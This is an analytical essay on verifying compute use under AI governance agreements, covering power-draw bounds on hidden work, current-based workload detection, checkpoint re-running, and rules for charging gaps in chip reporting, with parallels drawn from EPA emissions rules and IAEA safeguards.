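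Once a chip is out of its server, the verifier needs to know that it stayed out. Scher and Thiergart note that AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not running. For longer periods, inspectors could lock them in a cabinet with a tamper-evident seal and check the seal on the next visit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes the IAEA's seals for nuclear materials as the most significant precedent. Petrie and Aarne expect seals and round-the-clock cameras to be fairly simple to adapt, since data centers usually have the cameras already, but they warn that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken.

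The seal is useful only if the right chip is in the cabinet. Inspectors can verify a working chip's identity by having it sign a message, but a dead chip may not be able to sign, leaving only a serial number that someone may have copied. To check exported chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose that the US government pick serial numbers at random and have the owners ship those chips in for inspection, possibly with replacements lent from a reserve. Failed chips would suit this scheme well, since the operator doesn't need them back.

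### How much work a power reading allows

A chip with power may be idle, broken or busy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculate how far its power draw narrows the possibilities. They start from

power = r × F + W₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation takes, and W₀ is the overhead, meaning the power that the chip uses for everything else, such as leakage and cooling. The equation follows from the standard formula for digital circuits, in which energy goes into charging and discharging tiny capacitors. A faster clock means more operations per second but doesn't by itself change the energy per operation.

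To get the number of operations, the verifier would subtract the overhead and divide by r, but r varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies (which determine how many bits flip), how far the data has to travel and the supply voltage. The operator controls all of these, and a power meter doesn't show them. A small number of operations that each use a lot of energy can therefore produce the same reading as a large number that each use little.

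In tests of 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use, multiplying matrices on an A100 took between 0.786 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. A thousand joules could therefore power anywhere from 5 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations. Number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, data values by a factor of 1.9, and memory use by only 4%.

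The method assumes that nobody can forge the meter reading and that the operator did the work it declared. It calculates how much hidden work could also have run without raising the reading above what the declared work alone could produce.

One limit is spare energy. Let r_high and r_low be the most and least energy that a declared operation could take. The verifier has to accept any reading up to the declared work at r_high plus the highest plausible overhead. An operator who does that work at r_low, with the lowest overhead, can spend the difference on hidden work:

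spare energy = (r_high − r_low) × declared operations + (highest − lowest overhead energy).

Dividing this by r_hidden, the least energy that a hidden operation could take, gives the most hidden operations that the energy allows. The researchers express the result as a share of the chip's capacity, which is what it could do at the peak rate P over the whole metered period. If h is the declared work as a share of the same capacity, and ΔW₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead power, the energy limit is

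βen(h) = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔW₀ / (r_hidden × P).

The other limit is spare machine time. The declared work takes at least a share h of the period, and in the rest the chip can do γP operations per second, so hidden work can be at most (1 − h)γ. Both limits apply, and the bound is the smaller of the two:

β(h) = min[βen(h), (1 − h)γ].

### Results on the A100

| Input | Value | Source |
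|---|---|---|
| Energy per declared 16-bit operation | 1.10–2.19 picojoules | Matrix multiplications on different data |
| Overhead | 59.8–101.0 watts | 25 readings without declared work, from a cold chip to one that had just finished heavy work, widened by 5% for meter error |
| Least energy per hidden 8-bit operation | 0.51 picojoules | Increasing amounts of 8-bit work added to a fixed ten-second period |
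| Peak rate P in 16-bit | 312 × 10¹² per second | Nvidia's specification |
| Format ratio γ | 2 | Nvidia's specification |

With these inputs, the energy limit is about 2.14h + 0.26:

| Declared share of capacity, h | Energy limit | Time limit | Bound β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.00 | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

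The worst case is 1.16, when declared work takes up 42% of capacity. It exceeds 1 because hidden work can use the faster 8-bit format. If hidden work can use only 16-bit numbers, the worst case is 0.66.

Above 42%, the energy limit is looser than the time limit, so the meter adds nothing to what the verifier already knew from the declared work. At 40%, the meter helps only slightly, lowering the bound from 1.20 to 1.11.

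The true worst case may be lower than the formula's, because the formula sets each quantity to the value that most helps a cheating operator, and a real program may not achieve all of those values at once. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much a real program can hide by comparing two runs with the same declared work. One used data that took more energy to process, while the other used data that took less and used the saved energy for hidden work. At a declared share of 22%, where the formula allows 0.72 of capacity to be hidden, the second run hid up to 0.41 without exceeding the alarm level, though its most power-hungry repeat came within 1% of that level. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

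Extra restrictions, each added to those above it, lower the bound considerably:

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case |
|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| Re-running has measured how much energy the declared work needs | 0.34 |
| Hidden work takes as much energy as a real language-model layer | 0.071 |
| The chip was active and had its data loaded throughout | 0.059 |

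Re-running the declared work nearly closes the range between r_high and r_low. The figure of 0.34 allows for an assumed difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation between the operator's and the verifier's chips. Measurements on three more A100s agreed within 2–3%, but other kinds of chip could differ more.

The verifier must also know the clock speed, since a chip usually needs a higher voltage to run faster. Without it, the worst case stays at about 1. The researchers know of no ready-to-use method of observing the clock, although an antenna beside the rack might detect it.

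The next restriction is to assume that the hidden work is useful. The figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation comes from multiplying zeros, which isn't. A layer of a real language model, converted to 8-bit numbers, took at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy would be enough for only about a fifth as many operations. But the researchers tested only two versions of one layer, and other useful work might need less energy.

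The last restriction raises the lowest possible overhead from 59.8 to 69.7 watts. With all the restrictions in place, hidden work could still be 12% of the declared work when the declared share is 40%. This result shows how much a power meter could contribute if other evidence were much better than it is today.

### Applying the bound to one gap

Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed the bound for metered periods with declared work. In a gap, the verifier may have no confirmed work to rely on. The declared share h is then zero, and all energy above the lowest overhead could have gone into the run:

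operations in the gap ≤ (energy used − lowest overhead energy) ÷ r_hidden.

If this is more than the chip could do at γP, the usual charge applies.

Suppose chip C from the four-chip example is an A100. It reported at hour 5, trained at 40% utilisation for another half hour, failed, and restarted at hour 8. A trusted meter recorded 280 watts for that half hour and 75 watts from then until the restart, or 1.18 million joules in total. Overhead accounts for at least 0.65 million joules of this, which leaves at most 0.53 million for computation, enough for 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

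| Evidence about the three-hour gap | Charge (× 10¹⁸ operations) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.74 |
| Proof that the chip had no power for the last 2.5 hours | 1.12 |
| Meter readings, with the chip idle after it failed | 1.05 |
| Meter readings, with the chip off after it failed | 0.78 |
| Really done | 0.22 |

The energy calculation removes 84% of the charge. Proof that the chip was off for most of the gap would remove almost as much, and would not require measuring the energy per operation.

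A power meter lowers the upper bound on a chip's compute most when the chip did little work. For an idle A100 that drew 101 watts, the top of the measured idle range, the bound would be 13% of the chip's maximum compute. At 300 watts it would be 75%, and above about 378 watts the reading wouldn't lower the bound at all, because that much power could support 8-bit work at full speed.

The verifier would need new measurements for each type of chip, since an H100 doesn't use the same energy per operation as an A100. The A100 tests also covered a narrow range of clock speeds. An operator who lowered the clock and voltage might do hidden work using less than 0.51 picojoules per operation, and the bound would then be too low.

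The researchers also read energy use from the chip's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not in a dispute with the chip's owner. A separate meter on the power supply would also measure power conversion losses and possibly cooling, which would widen the range of possible overhead.

### Recognising the kind of work

The pattern of a chip's current over time contains information that its total energy use doesn't. Scher and Thiergart suggested that inspectors record the pattern of permitted work on the operator's own chips and later look for departures from it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea with a sensor clamped to the power cable of an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

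Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip sat idle, trained a language model, used the model to process and generate text, or did work unrelated to AI. A statistical detector learned the patterns of permitted work (idling and running the model) without any examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 stretches of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

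The chip was idle for 8.35 of those 8.8 hours. This helps with reporting gaps, because operators will often claim that a chip was idle during one. But Kimpson had only 28 minutes of test data for a chip generating text. Although the detector raised no alarms in that time, the data can't rule out a rate of up to six alarms an hour.

Even the alarm rate for idle chips could cause trouble in a large cluster. If one alarm per chip every 8.35 hours is typical, a four-hour outage on 1,000 idle chips would produce about 480 alarms.

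The detector also depends on good recordings of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip idled, so inspectors would notice that mistake. But if an operator includes training in the recordings, the detector can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work that would alert inspectors. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, repeat them over several sessions, and test the detector on known training that closely resembles the permitted work.

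None of this measures how many operations the chip did. Heim and colleagues distinguish workload classification, which identifies the type of work, from compute accounting, which measures its size. Kimpson's detector only classifies workloads. It uses 25 features of the current's pattern and, by design, excludes the current's strength.

An alarm means only that the work didn't match the declaration. Non-AI work and training that discarded all its results both set it off. An alarm is a reason to investigate and to keep the full charge for that period.

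The absence of an alarm doesn't bring the charge to zero either. It makes hidden training less likely, but an upper bound has to allow for training that the detector missed. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model (168 million parameters), and the disguises tested didn't adapt to the detector. A chip generating text also looks like it is doing permitted work, but under the European Commission's guidelines that work can count toward the training total if the text later helps to train the model.

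### Re-running work from saved models

If chips kept training through a gap, the saved copies of the model should show their progress. A verifier can start from one copy, repeat the training steps up to the next, and compare the result with that next copy.

In *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training, the person training the model splits the run into short segments. For each segment, they record the model's state at the start, the data used and the weights at the end. They publish a combined hash of these records before anyone knows which segments will be checked, because the verifier picks them using a random number generated later. The verifier re-runs the chosen segments and measures how far its results are from the recorded ones, relative to how much the model changed during each segment.

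The segments also have to fit together. *OVIG* (2026) arranges the saved states in one sequence from the declared starting model to the final one. *Training Witnesses* (2026) checks that the state after each update matches the state before the next, and ties the updates to signed records.

For a reporting gap, the verifier needs to sample only the segments from that period. If 5% of them are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one. Baker and colleagues note that the results may not match exactly even when the operator is honest, because they can depend on the type of chip and on small random variations in how it runs. The verifier would also need to do this work somewhere secure, since the records contain the operator's model and data.

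Re-running confirms that the declared work took place but, as with chip B earlier, this lowers the upper bound much less than it raises the lower one. For an A100 that trained in 16-bit at 40% utilisation throughout a gap, the possible totals are:

| Evidence | Most operations, as a share of 16-bit capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 2.00 |
| Re-running confirms the declared work | 1.60 |
| The same, with a trusted power meter | 1.51 |
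| The same, with the clock speed known and the energy of the declared work measured | 0.70 |
| All the restrictions behind the 0.059 result | 0.45 |
| Really done | 0.40 |

Re-running becomes much more useful in combination with a power meter, but only if the verifier also knows the clock speed.

The same difficulty applies to work for other projects. Suppose Reflection AI could prove exactly what its chips did in the 1.7 days of other use, and that this work ran at 20% of the 16-bit peak. The work would account for only a fifth of that time. Beam's worst-case total, with gaps counted at the 4-bit rate, would fall from 20.8 × 10²⁴ to 18.4 × 10²⁴, still far above the European threshold of 10 × 10²⁴.

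Operators may also have a reason to overstate the declared work, because it accounts for machine time that the verifier would otherwise count toward the run. Baker and colleagues suggest checking for jobs declared more than once and for computations that appear in the code but never ran. They consider the second problem harder.

Saved models can also help show when training happened. The operator can choose the date on a file, but if the verifier received the model's hash at noon, the model existed by noon. Baker and colleagues also suggest that the verifier could send a random value that changes the later results, which would show that the chips produced them after the value was sent. Together, the two checks place a stretch of training between known times. During a network fault, though, both messages may fail to get through, so the verifier can only tell that the work happened at some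 point during the outage.

Normal progress during an outage doesn't rule out other work, because the chips could have trained more efficiently than usual. Slower progress could mean the chips were broken, idle or working on something else.

To show that nothing else ran, the verifier needs a record of everything the chips did. Cankaya and colleagues intend their network recordings as raw evidence for such a check. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each chip could occasionally save a signed snapshot of its memory, which the verifier would compare with the declared run. They estimate that this would take one to five years to develop. If hidden work replaced the declared model in memory for a tenth of a gap, 29 snapshots at random times would have a 95% chance of catching it. A chip secure enough to take those snapshots during an outage could probably also keep a running total of its operations,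 which would eliminate the gap.

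## Choosing a charge for gaps when some may be deliberate

Some gaps will remain after the verifier has used all the outside evidence. For the worst-case total, the verifier charges them at the chip's fastest rate. An operator whose chips were broken at the time may find that harsh and ask for the run's average rate instead. A compromise is to charge the average rate up to an allowance, such as 1% of the chip-time, and the fastest rate beyond it. The calculations below are original except where the text names a source.

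A run like the two invented ones has 5% of its chip-time in gaps, 40% utilisation and a format ratio of 2. Capacity here means the computation all the chips could do at the peak rate P over the whole run. The readings record 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38 of capacity, and the chips could have done up to 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 of capacity during the gaps.

| Rule | Charge for gaps | Total | Possible work left out | Left out, as a share of the recorded total |
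|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest rate | 0.100 | 0.480 | 0 | 0 |
| Average rate | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.080 | 21% |
| Average up to 1%, then fastest | 0.084 | 0.464 | 0.016 | 4% |

In general, charging the average for a share *a* of the chip-time can leave out up to (γ − u) × *a* of capacity.

For the run on 41,000 chips, the three totals are 1.02, 0.85 and 0.99 × 10²⁶. With the allowance, the operator meets the cap of 1.00, which it couldn't before. But the chips could still have done 1.02, so the verifier would be accepting a small risk of passing a run that was 2% over.

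### When the average is fair

Using the recorded average to fill a gap is fair only if the missing hours resemble the recorded ones, as with missing survey answers. A fault in the verifier's own computers would probably lose records from a typical mix of busy and slow hours.

Charging gaps at the average utilisation of the reported hours gives too low a total if the operator deliberately hid busy hours. Those hours were above average, and removing them lowers the average further. Suppose 100 chips work for ten hours, half the time at 60% utilisation and half at 20%. If one unit of work is a chip-hour at full utilisation, they do 400 units. The operator then blocks the reports for 100 of the 500 busy chip-hours. The remaining 900 chip-hours contain 340 units, an average of 37.8%, so the verifier adds 37.8 units for the gap and gets 377.8. The operator has hidden about 22 units, or 5.6% of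 the work, without running any chip faster than usual.

Averaging also has no natural limit. The total comes to 40% of capacity however many reports are missing, while the possible hidden work keeps growing:

| Uncovered share | Possible hidden work, average rate | Possible hidden work, 1% allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% | 4% |
| 20% | 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 400% | 8% |

(Hidden work is again a share of the recorded total.)

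These are upper limits, reached only if the chips run at their published 8-bit peak throughout the gaps, which real programs rarely do. If the chips switched to 8-bit numbers but stayed at 40% utilisation, the hidden work in the 5% case would be about 5% of the recorded total.

### What operators do when they know the rule

Under the fastest-rate rule, a missing hour adds 2.0 units to the total whatever the chip did, while a reported hour of ordinary work adds 0.4. The operator therefore loses by withholding any report. (Once a gap has begun, extra work in it costs the operator nothing, so it may as well run the chips flat out. The bound already allows for that.)

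Under the average-rate rule, a missing hour adds only 0.4, and the operator gains whenever the chip does more than that. An allowance limits this gain but doesn't remove it. An operator close to the cap would have good reason to use the whole allowance on its busiest hours.

Air pollution data offer some evidence that people respond to predictable gaps in monitoring. Under the US Clean Air Act, some monitors take readings only once every six days, on a known schedule. *Unwatched Pollution*, a study in the *American Economic Review*, used satellite data and found significantly worse air on the days in between. The difference came from short-term reductions in pollution on monitored days, especially in high-pollution periods when a city was at greater risk of breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days.

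The inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later criticised the agency for posting the schedule online, according to E&E News' *Watchdog warns industry could foil air pollution monitors*. The auditors said this let companies adjust their emissions, but found no evidence of "malicious behavior" at any particular site.

Someone planning a training run needs to know how much compute they will be charged for a missing report, so the charging rule has to be public. The verifier can still keep the choice of which gaps to investigate secret.

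### Setting the allowance

The four cases on Meta's 4,000-server cluster show what each rule costs an honest operator. With 40% utilisation, γ = 2 and chips that did nothing during their gaps, the total would exceed real use by:

| Unrecorded time | Fastest rate | Average rate | 1% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server for one day per interruption | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One server for seven days per interruption | 8.2% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
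| The whole job for ten minutes per interruption | 34% | 6.8% | 30% |
| The whole job for ten of every 18 minutes | 625% | 125% | 616% |

The allowance covers ordinary repairs, but it hardly helps an operator whose whole cluster stops reporting at every failure. That operator needs a reporting system that keeps running when the job stops.

A fixed percentage of chip-time is also a poor way to define the allowance. On a run like Beam's, with 18% utilisation and a format ratio of 6, a 1% allowance could hide work equal to 33% of the recorded total. Keeping hidden work below 5% would require an allowance of about 0.15% of chip-time on that run, compared with 1.2% on the H100s. It makes more sense for the verifier to decide how many operations it is willing to overlook and calculate the chip-time from that.

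Allowances can also add up. At the ten-run site described earlier, where γ was 1, an allowance of 1% for each run would be ten chip-hours, or 100 across the site. If one run used all 100, the verifier could miss 60 units of compute, a sixth of what that run recorded. To limit the missed compute to 6 units, the ten runs would have to share a single allowance of ten chip-hours. The same applies to successive runs that train one model.

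### How the United States fills gaps in emissions data

American power plants have worked under a graduated rule of this kind for decades. Most plants that burn fossil fuels must measure their emissions continuously, and regulators use the figures to enforce limits on sulfur dioxide and other pollutants. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill in the missing hours by a fixed procedure. For sulfur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, gives these values:

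| Share of hours with valid data | Shorter gaps | Longer gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | Over 24 hours: 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | Over 8 hours: 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or that average if higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
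| Below 80% | The plant's maximum potential concentration | The same |

A plant with pollution controls can use a lower value in the bottom two rows if it shows that the controls were working during the gap. If it burned a mixture of fuels, it can keep separate records for each fuel, but must then use the value for the dirtiest one. Using the dirtiest fuel's value resembles charging a chip for its fastest number format.

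EPA (2021) says that plants have an incentive to minimize missing data because they don't want to overreport. Across 3,963 combustion units, only 0.6% of operating hours between 2015 and 2019 had missing or invalid data. About 42% of the missing hours were filled with values from the group most likely to overestimate emissions. This shows that records can be very good under a strict rule, but without a comparison to plants under a milder rule, it's hard to say how much the incentive contributed.

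EPA has also had trouble making leniency depend on proof. In 2001, it proposed letting plants use lower values for hours when their controls were running. To qualify, a plant would have had to use at least 720 hours of measurements to show how its operating data related to the amount of pollution its controls removed. EPA's *Revisions to the Definitions and the Continuous Emission Monitoring Provisions* (2002) describes strenuous objections to the cost of this work and doubts about its reliability. The agency dropped the requirement and adopted a simpler option, which let some plants keep separate records for the season when they normally ran their controls. A verifier who offers a lower charge in return for evidence about a gap should check that producing the evidence would cost the operator less than the lower charge would save.

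Applying the emissions table to chips would be a mistake, because a chip that trains steadily at 40% utilisation has an average, 95th percentile and recorded maximum all close to 40%. The charges in the first three rows would therefore be almost the same, and an operator could lose a fifth of its reports before the charge jumped to 200%. By then, the hidden work could roughly equal the recorded total.

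The intermediate steps work better for a power plant than for a chip because a plant's past readings are a better guide to its missing hours. Its fuel and equipment limit how quickly emissions can change, and its output separately indicates how heavily it was running. For nitrogen oxides and gas flow, the rules use that output by averaging past hours in the same range. A chip can go from idle to full speed in a moment, and even a trusted power meter leaves a wide range for the number of operations it could have performed.

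Overestimates also have milder consequences for power plants than for operators under a fixed compute cap. A plant in the trading programs can buy more permits to cover an overestimate. An operator can't buy room above the cap, so an overestimate could make a lawful run look like a violation.

### Why nuclear inspectors can measure again

Nuclear inspectors can recover from lost surveillance without charging for the gap. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, cameras and seals maintain "continuity of knowledge" while inspectors are away, which reduces the need to measure the same material repeatedly. A broken seal doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took anything, so inspectors verify the material itself. If all the declared uranium is there, a week without a working camera matters much less.

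Computation leaves no such stock. Chips look the same after an afternoon of training as after an afternoon of idling, so nobody can measure how many operations they did by examining them afterwards. A saved model can confirm the declared work, but it can't show that the chips did nothing else.

The problem with chips is closer to the nuclear cases in which re-measuring fails. In June 2022, Iran removed the equipment that the IAEA used to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal. IAEA (2025) reports that the agency lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that this cannot be restored. Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran showed them, but they couldn't determine from that count how many Iran had made.

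Re-measuring also requires access. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), published that November.

The glossary also describes a method of cheating that would suit an operator with an allowance. Plants that handle nuclear material in bulk, such as powder or liquid, usually have some "material unaccounted for" (MUF) because measurements are imperfect. In *diversion into MUF*, the plant removes material and records the loss openly, hoping it will pass as measurement error. Inspectors look for this by testing whether the discrepancy is too large to be chance and by tracking its total over time.

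A verifier could track gaps the same way. On the 4,000-server cluster, independent one-day repairs would leave between 0.21% and 0.25% of the chip-time uncovered in 95% of runs. A single run with 0.95% uncovered might have had a site-wide outage, but an operator with just under 1% uncovered on five runs in a row would deserve a closer look.

### Inspecting outages at random

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes finding forbidden training runs by inspecting a small random sample of chips. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save the model weights in its memory and keep a hash of them. The operator would store a *training transcript* containing the data, settings and intermediate weights for each run. An inspector would check each sampled chip's serial number, look for tampering and read its hashes. The operator would then have to produce transcripts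 that account for those hashes. A registry of chip owners would ensure that the sample was drawn from all the chips.

Suppose a run uses a share *q* of an owner's chips. If each chip saves λ snapshots a day on average and inspectors return every M days, one inspected chip reveals the run with probability

q × (1 − e^(−λM)).

The second factor is the chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. To find the run with probability *p*, inspectors need about

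log(1 − p) ÷ log[1 − q(1 − e^(−λM))]

inspections over its whole length.

In one of Shavit's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations uses about 4,000 H100s for a year. If the owner has 100,000 H100s, each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, and checks are monthly, then 60 inspections a year give a 90% chance of finding the run. If the owner has 10 million chips, the same chance requires about 6,000 inspections a year.

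The guarantee applies only to runs that use at least twice the limit, because a snapshot from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove that the run exceeded it. The verifier therefore can't use this method to determine whether the 41,000-chip run did 0.99 or 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations. But the verifier can also use random sampling to check whether the operator's outages were real, a question Shavit doesn't address.

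If 10% of outages are false and the verifier examines 30 at random, the chance of picking at least one false outage is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The 4,000-server cluster would have about 552 outages in 60 days, so the verifier would examine roughly one in 18. Before the verifier makes its selection, the operator should have to state the cause of every outage and keep any failed parts.

The 96% holds only if inspectors always recognise a false outage. If they recognise only half of them, the chance of catching one falls to 79%, and they would need to examine about 60 outages to raise it to 95%. A claim that a chip burned out is fairly easy to check by testing the chip, but a claimed network fault that ended last week is much harder to check because all the chips involved are healthy.

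Shavit's snapshots would help with large outages. If each chip saved one every ten days on average, a thousand chips that stopped reporting for four hours would save about 17 in total, though inspectors would have to read all thousand chips to collect them. An eight-chip server missing for a day would have only a 55% chance of saving any.

In another version of the design, the chip sends each hash to a trusted server and can't resume work until the server acknowledges it. A chip that lost its connection would stop at its next snapshot. With snapshots ten days apart, the chip would often stop far too late, and more frequent snapshots would slow down training.

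The verifier should choose which outages to check by picking missing server-days at random, so that larger outages are more likely to be selected. An operator that can fake one large outage doesn't need to fake many small ones. If all 4,000 servers stop reporting for four hours, that counts as one outage among 553, and a random sample of 30 outages would include it only about 5% of the time. Yet it accounts for 667 server-days, more than all the ordinary repairs together, so each server-day picked at random would have a 55% chance of belonging to it.

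Sampling by time also lets the verifier bound the work that could remain hidden. If inspectors find no false outages in 30 picks, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 10% of the missing time came from false outages. In the run with 5% of its time in gaps, this reduces the possible hidden work under averaging from 21% of the recorded total to about 2%. The 2% figure depends on inspectors recognising false outages and on the chips doing no more than average work during real ones.

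Shavit treats a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit, and suggests an investigation if an owner loses a large number of chips at once. If an operator refuses to cooperate over a single outage, no longer charging that gap at the average rate is probably enough of a penalty. If an inspector finds that an outage was false, the verifier should charge every gap in the run at the fastest rate, since the operator's other explanations are no longer credible.

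### How strict the rule should be

Only the fastest-rate rule keeps the total an upper bound. It also means the verifier does not have to guess why a report is missing, which helps greatly when the operator controls most of the evidence. Operators far below a cap can usually tolerate the extra charge. Operators close to the cap need leniency, but they also have the most to gain from hiding work. Similarly, the American cities' air improved most on monitored days when the cities were close to exceeding pollution limits.

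A strict rule also puts the burden of missing reports on the operator, who can reduce it with running totals, a backup connection and a separate device that keeps reporting when the job stops. If the verifier forgives missing reports, the operator has less reason to pay for any of these.

Honest operators cause most of their gaps by accident, and some gaps aren't the operator's doing. If the verifier's own server fails, charging the operator for the lost reports would be unreasonable. In an agreement between rivals, a verifier might deliberately discard reports to make the other side look guilty. The verifier should therefore charge a gap at the fastest rate only after the operator has had a chance to resend the lost reports.

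Severe charges may also encourage bad engineering. An operator might keep a faulty server running, or put off a security update, because a restart would leave a gap and incur the charge. Operators may also refuse to accept the rule. Shavit notes that the history of arms control suggests very strict verification can reduce compliance, and that developers would accept a 1% overhead on training compute much more easily than 20%. Under the fastest-rate rule with γ = 2, an operator that loses reports from its whole job for ten minutes at each interruption would give up a quarter of its limit.

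The benefit of strictness may also be small. Shavit points out that a model's error falls at best logarithmically as compute increases, so missing a violation of less than a factor of two may have limited consequences. The European Commission already accepts estimates within 30%, and hidden work equal to 4% of a run is a minor concern by comparison.

For the disclosure laws now in force, the arguments for leniency seem stronger. A small allowance with random checks would leave far less uncertainty than those laws already tolerate, and a developer who evades the threshold avoids some paperwork and oversight rather than a ban. A hard cap between rival states calls for a stricter charge, because each side needs to know the most compute the other could have used. The verifier should report the total with gaps charged at the fastest rate, and treat a figure above the cap as grounds for inspection,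 so that repeated network failures don't count as a violation.
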